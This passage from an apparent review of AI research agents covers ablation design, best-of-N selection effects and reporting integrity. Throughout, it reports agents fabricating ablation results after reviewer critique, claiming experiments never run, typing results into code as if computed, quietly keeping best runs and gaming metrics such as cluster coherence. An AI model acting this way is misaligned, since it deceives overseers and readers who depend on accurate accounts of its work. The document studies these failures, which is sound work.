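*AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) tested whether language models can propose useful ablations. In one task, a model read a paper up to the end of its method section and proposed five ablations. AI judges then compared these with the ablations in the full paper. In the other task, the model read a complete conference submission and proposed two missing ablations, and the judges compared these with those the human reviewers had requested.

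In the updated version of the benchmark, the best model, GPT-5.4, found 52% of the authors' ablations and 37% of the reviewers' suggestions. Models were better at suggesting parts to remove than at suggesting replacements. When asked for replacements, they often suggested changing a numerical setting, which does little to test whether the central idea works. Letting the model work as an agent with tools didn't help.

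Ten PhD students did clearly better on a small sample of papers. They scored 0.66 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.43 on F1, which is

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

where *P* is the share of proposed ablations that match the paper's and *R* is the share of the paper's ablations that the proposals cover. The students were mainly more selective.

Abramovich and Chechik checked 105 of GPT-5.4's proposals and found that 58 matched and only seven of the other 47 were valuable. A separate benchmark, *AbGen* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), supports the general finding for older models, whose ablation designs fell well short of human experts' in importance and soundness. *AbGen* also found automatic graders unreliable for this job, which is a reason not to take the exact scores in *AblationBench* too seriously.

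Newer models may well score higher, but a high score would not show that they plan ablations properly, because published papers also contain the mistakes described above. A model could match every ablation in a paper without accounting for overlap between two parts or the need to retune the reduced systems.

Wang and colleagues tested some of these skills more directly, though with very few tasks. Of 20 combinations of model and scaffold, 80% solved a task called "interaction-effect-discovery", but 45% solved "baseline-inflation-detector".

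### Running ablations and reading the results

Agents can carry out ablations in narrow settings. *AblateCell* (2026) describes an agent that reproduces the results of biology software and then removes parts of it. The agent completed the whole process in 88.9% of attempts and identified the parts that mattered most with 93.3% accuracy. However, these results come from a specialised agent and only three software projects.

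*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes whole papers, starting from a published paper and its code. Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4, edits the method until it beats the original, for up to 50 rounds. A language model then proposes ablations, and Claude Code writes them as separate scripts. The workflow has no step for retuning the ablated versions, so a component could look useful only because the settings happen to suit it.

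An ablation could not have caught one of the system's false gains. The task was to tell images of known classes from images of unknown ones, and the test program processed the two groups in separate batches. The agent added a step that normalised the data within each batch. Since every batch contained only one group, the batch's statistics helped reveal which group its images belonged to.

Removing this step would lower the score, so an ablation would make the step look valuable. A better test would mix known and unknown images in each batch. A real improvement should remain after that change, but this one would probably disappear.

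When an AI reviewer flagged a draft for having too few ablations, the system's writing agent often made up ablation results, and the review score went up. Miyai and colleagues told the agent not to invent data and gave it detailed, well-organised summaries of the real experiments. The summaries helped more than the instruction, but at least two of the three papers they selected for release still described additional experiments that never took place.

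Newer agents still misread controls that they designed themselves. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) tested ten agents on interpretability research. The agents used a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a model's activations into features that ideally each stand for one concept. They had to search about 131,000 features for the best one for a given concept, such as the Portuguese language.

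On the task about cats, Claude Opus 5 found a feature that responded to sentences about cats with a strength of 32.9. Claude then tested the feature on other texts, and it responded at 44.0 to "Copycat killer" and 24.5 to "Catalytic converter". The feature was detecting the letters "cat", so Claude correctly rejected it.

When looking for a Portuguese feature, the same model wrote matching sentences in three languages. The feature it chose scored higher on the English sentence (4.5) than on the Portuguese one (3.8), which should have ruled it out. The agent submitted it anyway, and steering with it produced no Portuguese. Another agent, using GLM-5.2, chose a feature for clinical symptoms even though it responded strongly to a medical history without any symptoms. The agent dismissed that response as negligible.

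Tan and colleagues used a random vector of equal length in their scoring:

steering score = 100 × max(0, (*T*ᶠ − max(*T*ᵇ, *T*ʳ)) / 4)

where *T*ᶠ, *T*ᵇ and *T*ʳ are the average ratings, from 0 to 4, of how strongly the concept appears with the chosen feature, with no steering and with the random vector. The best agent scored 31.5, compared with 57.8 for features chosen by experts. On telling relevant texts from irrelevant ones, the best agent was much closer, at 92.9 against 98.9.

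The steering gap between the agents and the experts may exaggerate the agents' weakness. The agents' search tool reported how features responded to texts but not the effects of steering with them, and some of the experts' features came from a public collection of steering examples. The misread controls are stronger evidence of weakness, because the agents could see the relevant numbers.

Other evidence on interpretability agents is limited. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that an agent's agreement with human explanations can hide problems in the evaluation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that current interpretability tools have not clearly helped these agents. In *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues built an agent that checks interpretability papers against their code and data. It agreed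 with human judges more than 80% of the time and found 51 problems that human reviewers had missed.

Nobody seems to have measured how often research agents retune an ablated system, match its size or test for interactions. *Autonomous Research Agents* found that independent checks for confounded comparisons in agents' experiments are nearly absent. More computing power alone may not help much. When *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) repeated an agent's projects on faster hardware, the average review score fell from 4.51 to 4.26. The paper attributes the lack of improvement to the agent's experimental design, although the result shows only that the hardware wasn't the limit.

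### Designing tests that could refute the claim

*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) argues that agents should spend less effort supporting a claim and more trying to refute it. It points out that tests quickly eliminate software that doesn't work, whereas an agent doing science can reanalyse the same data in many defensible ways, and each new analysis may add another plausible explanation without ruling any out. The paper proposes treating a result as incomplete until it comes with the best available attempt to refute it.

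In one demonstration, two agents analyzed the same American health survey with opposite instructions. One was told to find that people with more vitamin D had fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no connection. Both succeeded using defensible methods. For every 10 nmol/L of additional vitamin D, the first agent estimated a change of −0.045 points on a depression questionnaire (95% confidence interval −0.068 to −0.023). The second agent's estimate, converted to the same units, was +0.005 (−0.050 to +0.060).

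These estimates conflict less than they seem to, since the second agent's interval includes the first agent's estimate. The second analysis was less precise, and an agent asked to find no effect can always choose a test too imprecise to detect one. The example shows only what agents can do when asked for a particular answer, not how often they do it unprompted.

Fa and Culjak write mainly about biology and medicine, where a data analysis agent usually cannot run a new experiment. Their standard is easier to meet in machine learning, where the agent often can. For example, an agent that attributes a gain to part A can train a well-tuned system without A and check whether the gain disappears.

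Fa and Culjak's argument about effort fits machine learning less well. Researchers used to skip attempts at refutation because these took too much time. Fa and Culjak argue that if an agent can produce a supporting analysis with almost no effort, it can produce a critical one just as easily. That may be true for reanalysing existing data, but training runs cost money even when the code is easy to write. For a system with three parts, testing the full version and three single removals once each takes four runs, while testing all eight combinations of parts with three learning rates and five seeds takes 120.

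Trying to refute a claim can also produce errors. If an agent runs 20 independent checks on a true claim, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. The agent should therefore decide beforehand which checks matter. People should choose or review the most important checks, because an agent may miss its own mistakes.

### Judging a proposed ablation

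1. Write down the claim and the result that would refute it. "A helps" is too vague. "A adds at least two points to the full system after equal tuning" is something a test can refute.
2. List everything that changes when the part goes, including the model's size, training time and data. Where possible, replace the part with an ordinary one of the same size.
3. Tune both versions with the same number of attempts. If that costs too much, at least try a lower and a higher learning rate on the reduced version.
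4. Ask which other part could do the same job, and test the system without both.
5. For an intervention inside a network, compare it with random neurons or random vectors of equal length. If the claim is about a specific concept, add a meaningful direction for a different concept. Repeat an important result with a second ablation method.
6. Calculate how many seeds the smallest important effect requires. If the budget is too small, test fewer parts properly.
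7. Check in the logs that the part was really missing and that every reported run took place.

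## Selecting among many runs

An agent can run 100 fair experiments overnight and still report a false improvement, because it keeps whichever version scored best. Part of every score is luck, and the version with the best score has usually had good luck.

*Seed noise* is the variation between runs that differ only in their seed, usually measured by the standard deviation of their scores. The new email classifier averaged 90.9%, with seed noise of about 0.6 points. If an agent tries 20 changes that make no difference and runs each one once, the best of the 20 will score about 92% on average. That is an apparent gain of about 1.1 points, which is more than the new classifier's lead over the old one.

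A loop such as AutoResearch compares each change with the best score so far. If no change makes any difference, the second run has a one in two chance of beating the first, the third has a one in three chance of beating both, and so on. After a starting run and 100 useless changes, the expected number of "improvements" is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101 ≈ 4.2

Most of them would come early, so the log would look like a real search that was gradually running out of ideas.

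In Karpathy's chart of AutoResearch results, the last improvement that the agent kept is labeled "random seed 42 -> 137". A commenter noticed this in a Hacker News thread started by simonpure. Changing the seed only reruns the same method with different random numbers, but the agent kept the change because the result was better.

### The best of N equal methods

Suppose *N* methods all have the true score *μ*, and each measured score adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation *σ*. The expected score of the apparent winner is

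*μ* + *σκ*

where *κ* is the expected largest value among *N* draws from a standard normal distribution:

| Number of methods | Expected exaggeration if the noise is one point |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 1.8 |
| 150 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |

Anthropic compared about 150 methods in one study of automated alignment research. With 150 methods, the winner should appear 2.6 points better than it is. This exaggeration keeps growing as *N* increases, though slowly.

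The researcher can remove the luck from the winner's score by training the winning configuration again with new seeds and scoring it on a fresh test set. The luck in the first score does not carry over, so the new score is right on average. If seed noise is 1 point per run, averaging over five new seeds reduces it to 1/√5, or about 0.45 points.

Testing a claim about a method requires both new seeds and a fresh test set. The winning method may happen to suit the old test cases, and new seeds alone would not reveal this. A fresh test set alone can show that a model really is better, but the improvement may come from a lucky seed. It would be sensible to use that model, but other people who apply the method will get different seeds and may not see the same improvement.

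In practice, some methods are better than others. If their true scores vary with standard deviation *s*, the share of the winner's lead over the average method that is real is, on average,

*s*² / (*s*² + *σ*²)

For *s* = 0.5 and *σ* = 1, this is 20%. The best of 150 methods would then appear about 3 points above the average but really be about 0.6 points above it, with the rest of the apparent lead due to luck.

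### Loops that overstate their progress

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this effect in loops where small language models rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions. The loop scored them on a fixed set of questions and kept the best one if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 questions that the loop never used.

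After up to 20 rounds, the loops that chose between versions using 16 questions reported scores 13 to 20 points above their accuracy on the unused questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The first rewrite of a simple one-sentence instruction often really improved it, but most later rewrites made it worse.

The results were starker when Hu and Tang started a newer model from an instruction that was already good:

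| Task and number of questions used for selection | Reported gain | Gain on unused questions |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying questions, 16 | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| Classifying questions, 256 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Classifying bank queries, 16 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| Classifying bank queries, 256 | 3.3 | 1.8 |

Each figure is an average of only four runs, so the exact values are uncertain. In four more runs of each kind, the reported gains again exceeded the real gains by much more with 16 questions than with 256.

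Keeping a change only if it passes a significance test did not help in Hu and Tang's experiments. On the question-classifying task it made the final accuracy 7 to 12 points worse, because on such small sets a strict test also rejects many real improvements. Scoring the first and the current instruction on 64 fresh questions worked better. This added a tenth to the loop's compute and removed the exaggeration on average, although a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points. So it can make sense to use a loose rule for accepting changes during the search, as long as researchers don't report the loop's own score as the result.

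Agents also select the best run when no loop requires it. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) summarises a case study, InnovationEval, in which agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best one for each dataset. The agents mentioned this in passing or not at all, though their transcripts show that they knew what they were doing. Little of the claimed improvement remained without the selection. The AI judges that Luo and colleagues tested had a related fault. They looked at test scores when choosing which experiment to report.

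When an agent is being tested, its score from a single run can be very noisy. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports on 60,000 attempts at software tasks and finds that an agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was counted. An improvement of two or three points from one run may therefore be noise.

### Twelve weeks of AutoResearch at Amazon

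Chandran and colleagues ran AutoResearch for twelve weeks on two parts of Amazon's book recommendations. System A gives each book a position in a mathematical space, so that books that interest the same customers lie close together. Its score, Recall@6, measures how often the six nearest books include the customer's actual next purchase. System B sorts books into clusters, then into smaller clusters inside those. Its score is

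weighted coherence = 0.5*L*₁ + 0.3*L*₂ + 0.2*L*₃

where *L*₁, *L*₂ and *L*₃ are the average similarities between books in the same cluster at the first three levels.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Time per experiment | 9–19 hours, several GPUs | 6–52 minutes, one GPU |
| Experiments | More than 60 | More than 150 |
| Hand-tuned baseline | 3.79% | 0.348 |
| Best result | 6.90% | 0.735 |
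| Improvement | 1.82 times | 2.1 times |

The 6.90% is itself a best-of-*N* figure, the highest score when Chandran and colleagues tested the winning model on purchases from 11 different dates. The average was 6.18%, which is 1.63 times the baseline. This is the better estimate of the improvement, which is still large. Neither system's gains had yet been shown to lead to more purchases by real customers.

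The team describes five recurring failures:

- *Infrastructure fragility.* Timeouts, memory errors and similar faults ruined 18% of System A's experiments. In one System B campaign, 11 experiments in a row were wasted before a person stepped in.
- *Memory decay.* System B's agent tried training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) at least six times, although this had already failed and its instructions said not to test it again. Agents justified such repeats by arguing that the circumstances were different this time.
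- *Stagnation.* The agent made five changes in a row that left coherence within 0.008 of where it had been, which was within the noise, and did not recognise that the approach had run its course.
- *Ignoring the cost.* The agent treated a 15-hour experiment much like a 30-minute one. It also spent ten experiments in a row on an idea with a negligible benefit.
- *Metric fixation.* The agent raised the score without asking whether the score still measured anything useful.

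Memory decay and stagnation make the selection problem worse. An idea that doesn't work but has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck has a 26% chance of passing at least once in six attempts. If an agent makes five adjustments that have no real effect and keeps the best result, noise alone will improve its score by an average of 1.2 standard deviations.

Metric fixation is a different problem, and repeating the experiment cannot reveal it. System B's agent found that it could raise coherence by allowing more clusters, because smaller clusters contain more similar books. But at the deeper levels, many clusters shrank to a single book, which is useless for browsing. The score would still have been higher with new seeds and new books.

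The team limited the number of levels and added a measure of whether the clusters were usable. After that, none of the 15 campaigns met all three of its targets for coherence, genre purity and cluster size. The team had to interpret the agent's failures itself. It concluded that the targets conflicted and designed a separate step outside the model to deal with the conflict.

### Three remedies and the cost of a run

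Chandran and colleagues group their remedies under the words *prevent*, *persist* and *redirect*.

To prevent wasted runs, System A used a second model to correct each training script before it ran. On its first use, the second model fixed 14 bugs, including one that would have run a job meant for eight GPUs on a single GPU for more than ten hours. System B instead went back to the last working version after a failure.

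Both systems carried a file of results and instructions from one campaign to the next so that findings would persist. This helped only partly, since the ban on 100 epochs was in that file.

System A called a third model to redirect a stuck search when the best score had risen by less than 8% over five experiments. With a window of three experiments, the system reacted to noise. The third model's most useful suggestion was to describe each book by the books that customers bought with it, and Recall@6 rose from 5.48% to 5.98% over the next three experiments. In System B, a person gave this kind of advice between campaigns.

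The value of checking an experiment before running it depends on how long a failed run takes. If 18% of experiments fail and each takes 14 hours, failures waste about two and a half hours per experiment, so a careful review easily saves more time than it takes. If each takes 30 minutes, failures waste about five minutes per experiment, and it may be faster to let them happen. Run time matters in the same way when deciding whether to repeat a result. Unless they run in parallel, five more seeds take nearly three days at 14 hours each and less than three hours at 30 minutes each.

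The evidence for the remedies is suggestive. System A's best score rose from 4.17% with one agent to 5.48% with the script-fixing model and 6.90% with all three. But each stage also built on the experiments before it, and Chandran and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of the remedies from the effect of the earlier experiments.

### Lessons from luck

A better memory would stop an agent from repeating failed experiments, but it can also preserve a wrong conclusion. If a good idea fails once because of an unlucky seed and the agent writes "this doesn't work" in its notes, it may never try the idea again.

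*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether models let chance results influence later choices in this way. In each of 256 invented situations, an agent had to choose between two tools for a routine job. In one example, the first tool had succeeded in 202 of its last 240 runs and the second in 145 of 240. The previous run had used the better tool and failed because of a temporary error. A model wrote a lesson from that run. A new session of the same model then received the lesson, the previous run's result, and the full record for both tools, and chose a tool for the next run.

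Across 11 models, the new session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time when it was given the lesson and 0.4% of the time when it was given an irrelevant note instead. It knew about the failure in both cases. The lesson contained no new evidence, since everything in it came from a run the model already knew about.

Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 27.7%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. The effect was 4 percentage points when the record included a statement that failures were independent, and 18 when it didn't. Without that statement, a model could reasonably infer from a recent failure that the tool was broken, so not every switch was a clear mistake. When the worse tool had succeeded by chance, the lesson hardly changed the next choice.

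Part of the cause may be the instruction for writing lessons, which came from an existing memory system. After a failed run, the model had to work out why it had failed and how to prevent this, which assumes that something was wrong with the decision. Adding a note to judge the decision by what the agent knew at the time lowered the rate from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using one instruction after both successes and failures, with the option to say that nothing needed to change, lowered it to 3.1%. Neither remedy helped every model, and Nakayashiki did not test whether they would stop a model from learning about a tool that really had broken.

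The study involved choosing between tools, not training models, and the agent read only one lesson. But agents make a similar mistake in real experiments. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026) describes 153 runs in which 18 models tried to train a small language model to a fixed loss in fewer steps. The weaker models abandoned whole families of ideas after a run on one seed and treated their own crashes as proof that an idea was bad. The stronger ones repeated borderline results on three seeds and went back to failed ideas when the rest of the method had changed. Opus 5 beat its own best result by retrying a setting under a new recipe.

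An agent's notes should record what happened as well as the conclusion. An agent that later reads "Failed once, 0.4 points below the baseline, seed noise 0.6, learning rate not tuned" can see that the idea has not been ruled out. If the note is "Failed on five seeds, 3 points below the baseline", the agent has good reason to move on.

### Correcting for the number of attempts

A *p*-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if the change made no difference. If 12 useless changes are each tested at the usual threshold of 0.05, there is a 46% chance that at least one will pass. The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the threshold by the number of tests. In a task from Wang and colleagues' benchmark, a supervisor tells the agent to report only the one significant result out of 12, which has *p* = 0.031. The corrected threshold is 0.05/12, or 0.0042, so the result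 is not significant.

Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false positive, which makes it strict when there are many tests. If the aim is a list of promising changes, it may be enough to limit the share of false ones. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) uses the Benjamini–Hochberg method for this. The researcher sorts the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank *k* for which

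*p*ₖ ≤ 0.05 × *k*/*m*

All changes up to that rank pass. With 60 tests, a change needs a *p*-value below about 0.0008 to pass on its own, but the ten changes with the smallest *p*-values all pass if the tenth smallest is below 0.0083.

Both methods require an accurate count of the tests, and an agent may not be able to supply one. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. Four leading agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time. Some corrected for multiple tests, but the correction was insufficient because they had also used the data to choose which tests to run, and the count did not include those choices.

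Gunsilius and colleagues instead run the agent again on many subsamples of the data and see how its choice of analysis depends on the results. They calculate

*λ* = P(agent chooses this analysis | its result looks this good) / P(agent chooses this analysis)

If the agent is *λ* times as likely to choose an analysis when the result looks good, Bayes' rule gives a corrected *p*-value of *λ* times the original. With *λ* = 2, *p* = 0.03 becomes 0.06. In simulations, this correction brought the rate of false findings close to the intended 5%. In one real dataset, GPT-6 Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search but still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. But the correction requires running the agent many times, and for most machine learning experiments it is simpler to test the chosen method on new data.

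Applying the correction during the search creates a further risk. In *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026), a search had to clear a bar adjusted for its number of trials, and it correctly reported when there was nothing to find. But a trial with a nearly average score could lower the bar, so an agent could in principle make success easier by running pointless experiments. The paper's remedies include a bar that can never fall.

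### Registering the analysis in advance

The most direct way to limit selection is to decide what counts as the result before any results exist. In *preregistration*, researchers record the main question, the metric, the number of runs and the analysis in a document they cannot change later. They can still explore the data afterwards, but readers can tell which analyses were planned.

Nakayashiki's study is a thorough example. Before the main experiment, Nakayashiki published the plan, code and test cases with a public timestamp. The program contacted models only after confirming that these files were unchanged, and the planned analysis then ran once. Earlier trial runs had influenced the design, but the result includes none of their data.

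Hu and Tang's study shows why it helps to retest exploratory results on new seeds. In their exploratory runs, with three seeds, one loop seemed to make the model worse at classifying bank queries. They registered this as a hypothesis and tested it on eight new seeds, and the decline did not reappear.

An agent can follow the same principle. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) describes an agent that writes its statistical test before it generates any data for a hypothesis and cannot change the test afterward, even if it returns to that hypothesis later. The scaffold should store the plan where the agent cannot edit it. However, registration does not improve a bad metric. Amazon's agent could have registered weighted coherence in advance and still produced useless clusters.

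For a search over many runs, the whole procedure is:

1. Before the search, fix one primary metric, the number of runs and the rule for choosing finalists. Add a second measure that would expose an empty gain in the first, such as cluster size.
2. Run the baseline on at least five seeds to estimate the noise. In Prime Intellect's experiment, the agents received an estimate that was slightly too large, and those that measured the noise themselves were concentrated among the best performers.
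3. Log every run, including crashes and abandoned ideas, with its seed and settings. The protocol in *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) forbids dropping failed seeds, since a method that fails on two seeds out of five is worse than the average of the other three suggests.
4. Retrain the finalists and the baseline on the same number of new seeds, and leave out the scores that got the finalists selected. To accept a record, Prime Intellect required the average loss over eight fixed seeds to beat the target by a margin that luck alone would clear about once in a thousand attempts.
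5. Correct for the number of finalists if the claim rests on this comparison. With five finalists tested on fresh data, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.01. With all 100 candidates tested on the original data, it would be 0.0005.
6. Freeze the winner, retrain it and the baseline on further new seeds, and use the final test set once. This step is still necessary after the finals. If five equally good finalists each get five runs with one point of seed noise, the best average will be about half a point too high.
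7. Report the final score with its uncertainty and the number of methods tried.

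## Drawing conclusions and reporting them

An agent can run a sound experiment and still write a false paper about it. Suppose the step that strips quoted text raised the email classifier's accuracy by 0.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.5 to 2.1, and that the company would care about a gain of two points. The agent could go wrong in several ways:

- It concludes that stripping doesn't help, although the interval includes a gain of two points.
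- It remembers an earlier paper with a gain of 0.3 points and takes its own 0.3 as confirmation, although the data fit a gain of zero almost as well.
- It admits under "Limitations" that the test was too small, but keeps its conclusion and leaves the budget for a larger test unspent.
- It writes that it used ten seeds, because the plan called for ten, when it ran nine.

To claim that stripping has no important benefit, the agent would need an interval entirely below two points, such as −0.6 to 1.2. With the interval it has, it can only report that the test was inconclusive.

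### Papers that do not match the work

*Into the Unknown* shows how often agents misdescribe their own work. Ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. A team from Carnegie Mellon University and other institutions gave nine agents the original papers, the code and data, and a detailed description of each task. The agents had no time limit, and when one stopped, the team restarted it, up to five times, until the agent judged its own paper complete.

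A paper passed the integrity check only if it broke none of the rules of conduct for its problem. These rules covered anything that would make the work untrustworthy regardless of its results, such as reporting a number that cannot be traced to a log. The agents received the rules in advance. An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, compared each paper with its code and logs and found at least one violation in 114 of the 135 papers. The scientists had also set conditions for a successful follow-up, and no paper met all of them.

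The most common defects were a mismatch between the paper and its code (90 papers), numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence (85), and claims of work the agent had not done (68). Less often, agents used held-out data during development (23), drew misleading comparisons or conclusions (21), or misreported the baseline's results (15). In two papers, the agent typed results into the code and presented them as computed.

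| Agent, 15 papers each | Passed the integrity check | Paper and code disagree | Numbers contradict evidence | Claims of work not done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Each of the other six | 0 | 11–15 | 11–14 | 9–12 |

A paper fails if it breaks a single rule, so some of the 114 failures come from small mistakes. But the strict standard does not explain the gap between the agents. If following 90% of the rules were enough to pass, GPT-6 Astra would pass 13 papers and the next two agents nine each, while the other six would still pass none.

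A better reason for caution is that GPT-6 Astra is both the judge and the best agent. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. It passed 12, compared with GPT-6 Astra's six, but it also rated OpenAI's agents well ahead of the rest. OpenAI's lead therefore probably does not depend heavily on the choice of judge, although the number of failures does.

*Into the Unknown* also examines the logs of 64 runs. In 58 of them, the agent treated a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement, or accepted a result despite evidence against it. For example, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of function at two settings each, but its launch script left out all four runs at one setting. It then based its completion check on the launch script's list. The check reported 41 of 41 runs complete, and the agent relied on it in later reviews. A check against the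 original plan would have revealed the four missing runs.

In 34 runs, the agent documented that it had missed a requirement instead of fixing the problem. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol's new method did worse than the baseline on the full dataset and on all three additional materials. After many attempts to improve the method, the agent wrote its paper about these results. This was honest, but the agent had no deadline and could have tried a different approach.

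### Real numbers in the wrong place

When a number in an agent's paper is wrong, it is usually a real result that the agent mislabeled. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 211 reported results from 18 agent-written papers against the agents' files and found that 53 had no proper support. Of these, 47 appeared in the files but belonged to a different run, metric or model, and the other six had no source there.

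In one case, an agent reported a standard deviation as an average error. In another, it reported the baseline's score as its own method's. A reported "overhead multiplier" of 1.57 matched only a log line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

Simply searching the files for a number accepted about nine in ten of the unsupported results, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a checker that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the file path and column names around it in the results. The checker then repeats the comparison with slightly different values. For 0.4583, it tries ten values between 0.4573 and 0.4593, and it certifies the original only if none of them matches equally well.

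Human annotators confirmed 78 of the 85 results that the checker certified. But the checker certified only about a quarter of all results, and most of the others were properly supported too, so a person should review an uncertified number before blaming the agent. Claude Opus 5.5, working from the same evidence, recognised nearly all the supported results but also accepted 19 of the 47 misplaced ones.

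### Flaws that agents found and left in

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran eight agents on 100 research tasks from seven fields. Most tasks gave the background and the open question from a recent paper, but not its answer. An AI judge then searched the code, logs and reports of all 800 runs for 45 kinds of failure.

| Failure | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Found a serious flaw in its own work but did not fix it | 82.5% |
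| Exaggerated findings or hid negative results | 78.1% |
| Wrote code that differs from the described method | 72.1% |
| Made claims that do not trace to any run | 60.5% |

These rates are probably too high, because the judge was asked for 25 to 40 separate issues in each run. The judge agreed fairly well with human experts on 50 runs, but the experts had used the same 50 runs to refine the categories. The individual cases are stronger evidence because they quote the agents' files.

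One agent compared a simple model with a neural network baseline for forecasting the energy demand of heating and cooling systems, and reported that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. But the neural network's R² was only 0.076, where 0 is no better than always predicting the average and 1 is perfect. Such networks usually exceed 0.6, and the agent had that information. In its own review, it called the baseline "almost certainly broken" and the headline finding "uninterpretable". It still opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure, without retraining the network.

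Another agent, using MiniMax-M3, tested a published method for helping a robot pick up objects. To save computing time, it shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels and trained for 12 epochs instead of 139. The robot never succeeded, whereas in the original paper it succeeded 82% to 91% of the time. The agent listed these cuts among the reasons for the gap but still declared the hypothesis "falsified in its strong form", although its experiment was too weak to refute it.

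Agents also mistook the output of broken programs for discoveries. One agent using DeepSeek V4 Pro rebuilt a method that estimates the time of day from gene activity. Its version gave nearly the same time for every sample and scored 16.7%, the same as guessing. The agent presented this as evidence that the original method depends on special features of biological data, although the obvious explanation was a bug.

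### A gain that matched too well

In a further case from Fei and colleagues, a correct-looking number hid the problem. The agent, again using MiniMax-M3, had to sort noisy pulses into classes. It generated its own pulses from the formula

*V*(*t*) = *A*(*e*^(−*t*/*τ*₂) − *e*^(−*t*/*τ*₁))

where *A* sets the height of the pulse, and *τ*₁ and *τ*₂ set how quickly it rises and falls. Each class had its own range of values for these three numbers. The agent then added noise.

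Before classifying the pulses, the agent replaced each one with a smooth curve fitted with the same formula. A good fit removes the noise and recovers the values of *A*, *τ*₁ and *τ*₂. Because the agent had chosen those values according to the class, the fit put the label back into the input in an easily readable form. Accuracy rose from 40% to 68.8%.

The agent's gain exactly matched the 28.8 points that the original paper had reported for this step, and the agent took this as validation. But the gain came from generating the pulses with the same formula that the agent then fitted to them. Real pulses may not follow that formula, so the result is hardly any evidence that the step works on them. The agent should have used real recordings, or at least generated the pulses with a different formula.

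Another agent, trying to explain why four materials break down at different temperatures, wrote the published temperatures into the target that its model had to fit. The model then matched them to within about 0.1 degrees, but this was not an independent reproduction. An AI grader still gave the conclusion 0.9 out of 1 for agreement with the original paper.

### Why other studies found honest reports

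*NeuriCo* (2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, is more encouraging about honesty. It describes a public system that takes a research idea through literature review, experiments and analysis. The system carried out 180 runs on more than 60 machine learning ideas over 20 weeks of a community competition. Its agents honestly reported null results and were good at reviewing literature and selecting data, but they could not judge the quality of research. Kirgis and colleagues also found no misrepresentation in the final papers from their shadow evaluations.

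The difference cannot come from the model alone, because Claude Opus 4.8 wrote both papers in the main shadow evaluations, and all 15 papers it wrote in *Into the Unknown* failed the integrity check.

Different definitions of misreporting probably explain more. Kirgis and colleagues looked for agents that hid or misrepresented experiments to make a conclusion more attractive, and *NeuriCo* praises honesty about null results. *Into the Unknown* fails a paper for a mismatch even if it doesn't make the results look better. An agent that writes "We found no improvement over ten seeds" after running nine would be honest about its null result and still fail.

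Fei and colleagues' findings fit this explanation. Their judge found invented results in only three of Opus 4.8's 100 runs, while claims without proper support were about equally common in all eight systems.

Kirgis and colleagues told the main agents to double-check their subagents' work, which may be why no false reports from subagents reached the final papers. The agents in *Into the Unknown* also knew the rules on honest reporting, so a general rule is not enough. Telling agents to carry out a specific check may work better, though nobody has compared the two directly.

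The tasks also differed. The scientists in *Into the Unknown* required particular experiments, records and levels of performance, so agents had many more things they could claim falsely. Reporting a null result may be easier when the task is only to try out an idea.

### Can the agent tell signal from noise?

Rewolinski and colleagues test an agent's conclusions by giving it data in which there is nothing to find. Suppose a company asks whether long emails are more likely to be complaints. The procedure is:

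1. The agent analyses the data and answers on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).
2. The researcher makes five kinds of change that should not affect the answer. They add irrelevant columns, replace the column names with generic ones, swap the names around, or tell the agent that they expect a yes or a no. The agent analyses the data 20 times with each change, which gives 100 answers.
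3. The researcher shuffles every column separately. Each column keeps its values, but an email's length now sits beside some other email's label, so any remaining relationship is due to chance. The agent repeats the 100 analyses on shuffled data, with the same five kinds of change.
4. The researcher compares the two sets of answers.

The *Yes check* tests whether the average answer on the real data is reliably above 50. The researcher draws 10,000 random samples from the 100 answers, with repeats allowed, and calculates the average of each. The agent passes if fewer than 5% of these averages are 50 or below.

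The *Overlap check* compares the answers on real and shuffled data:

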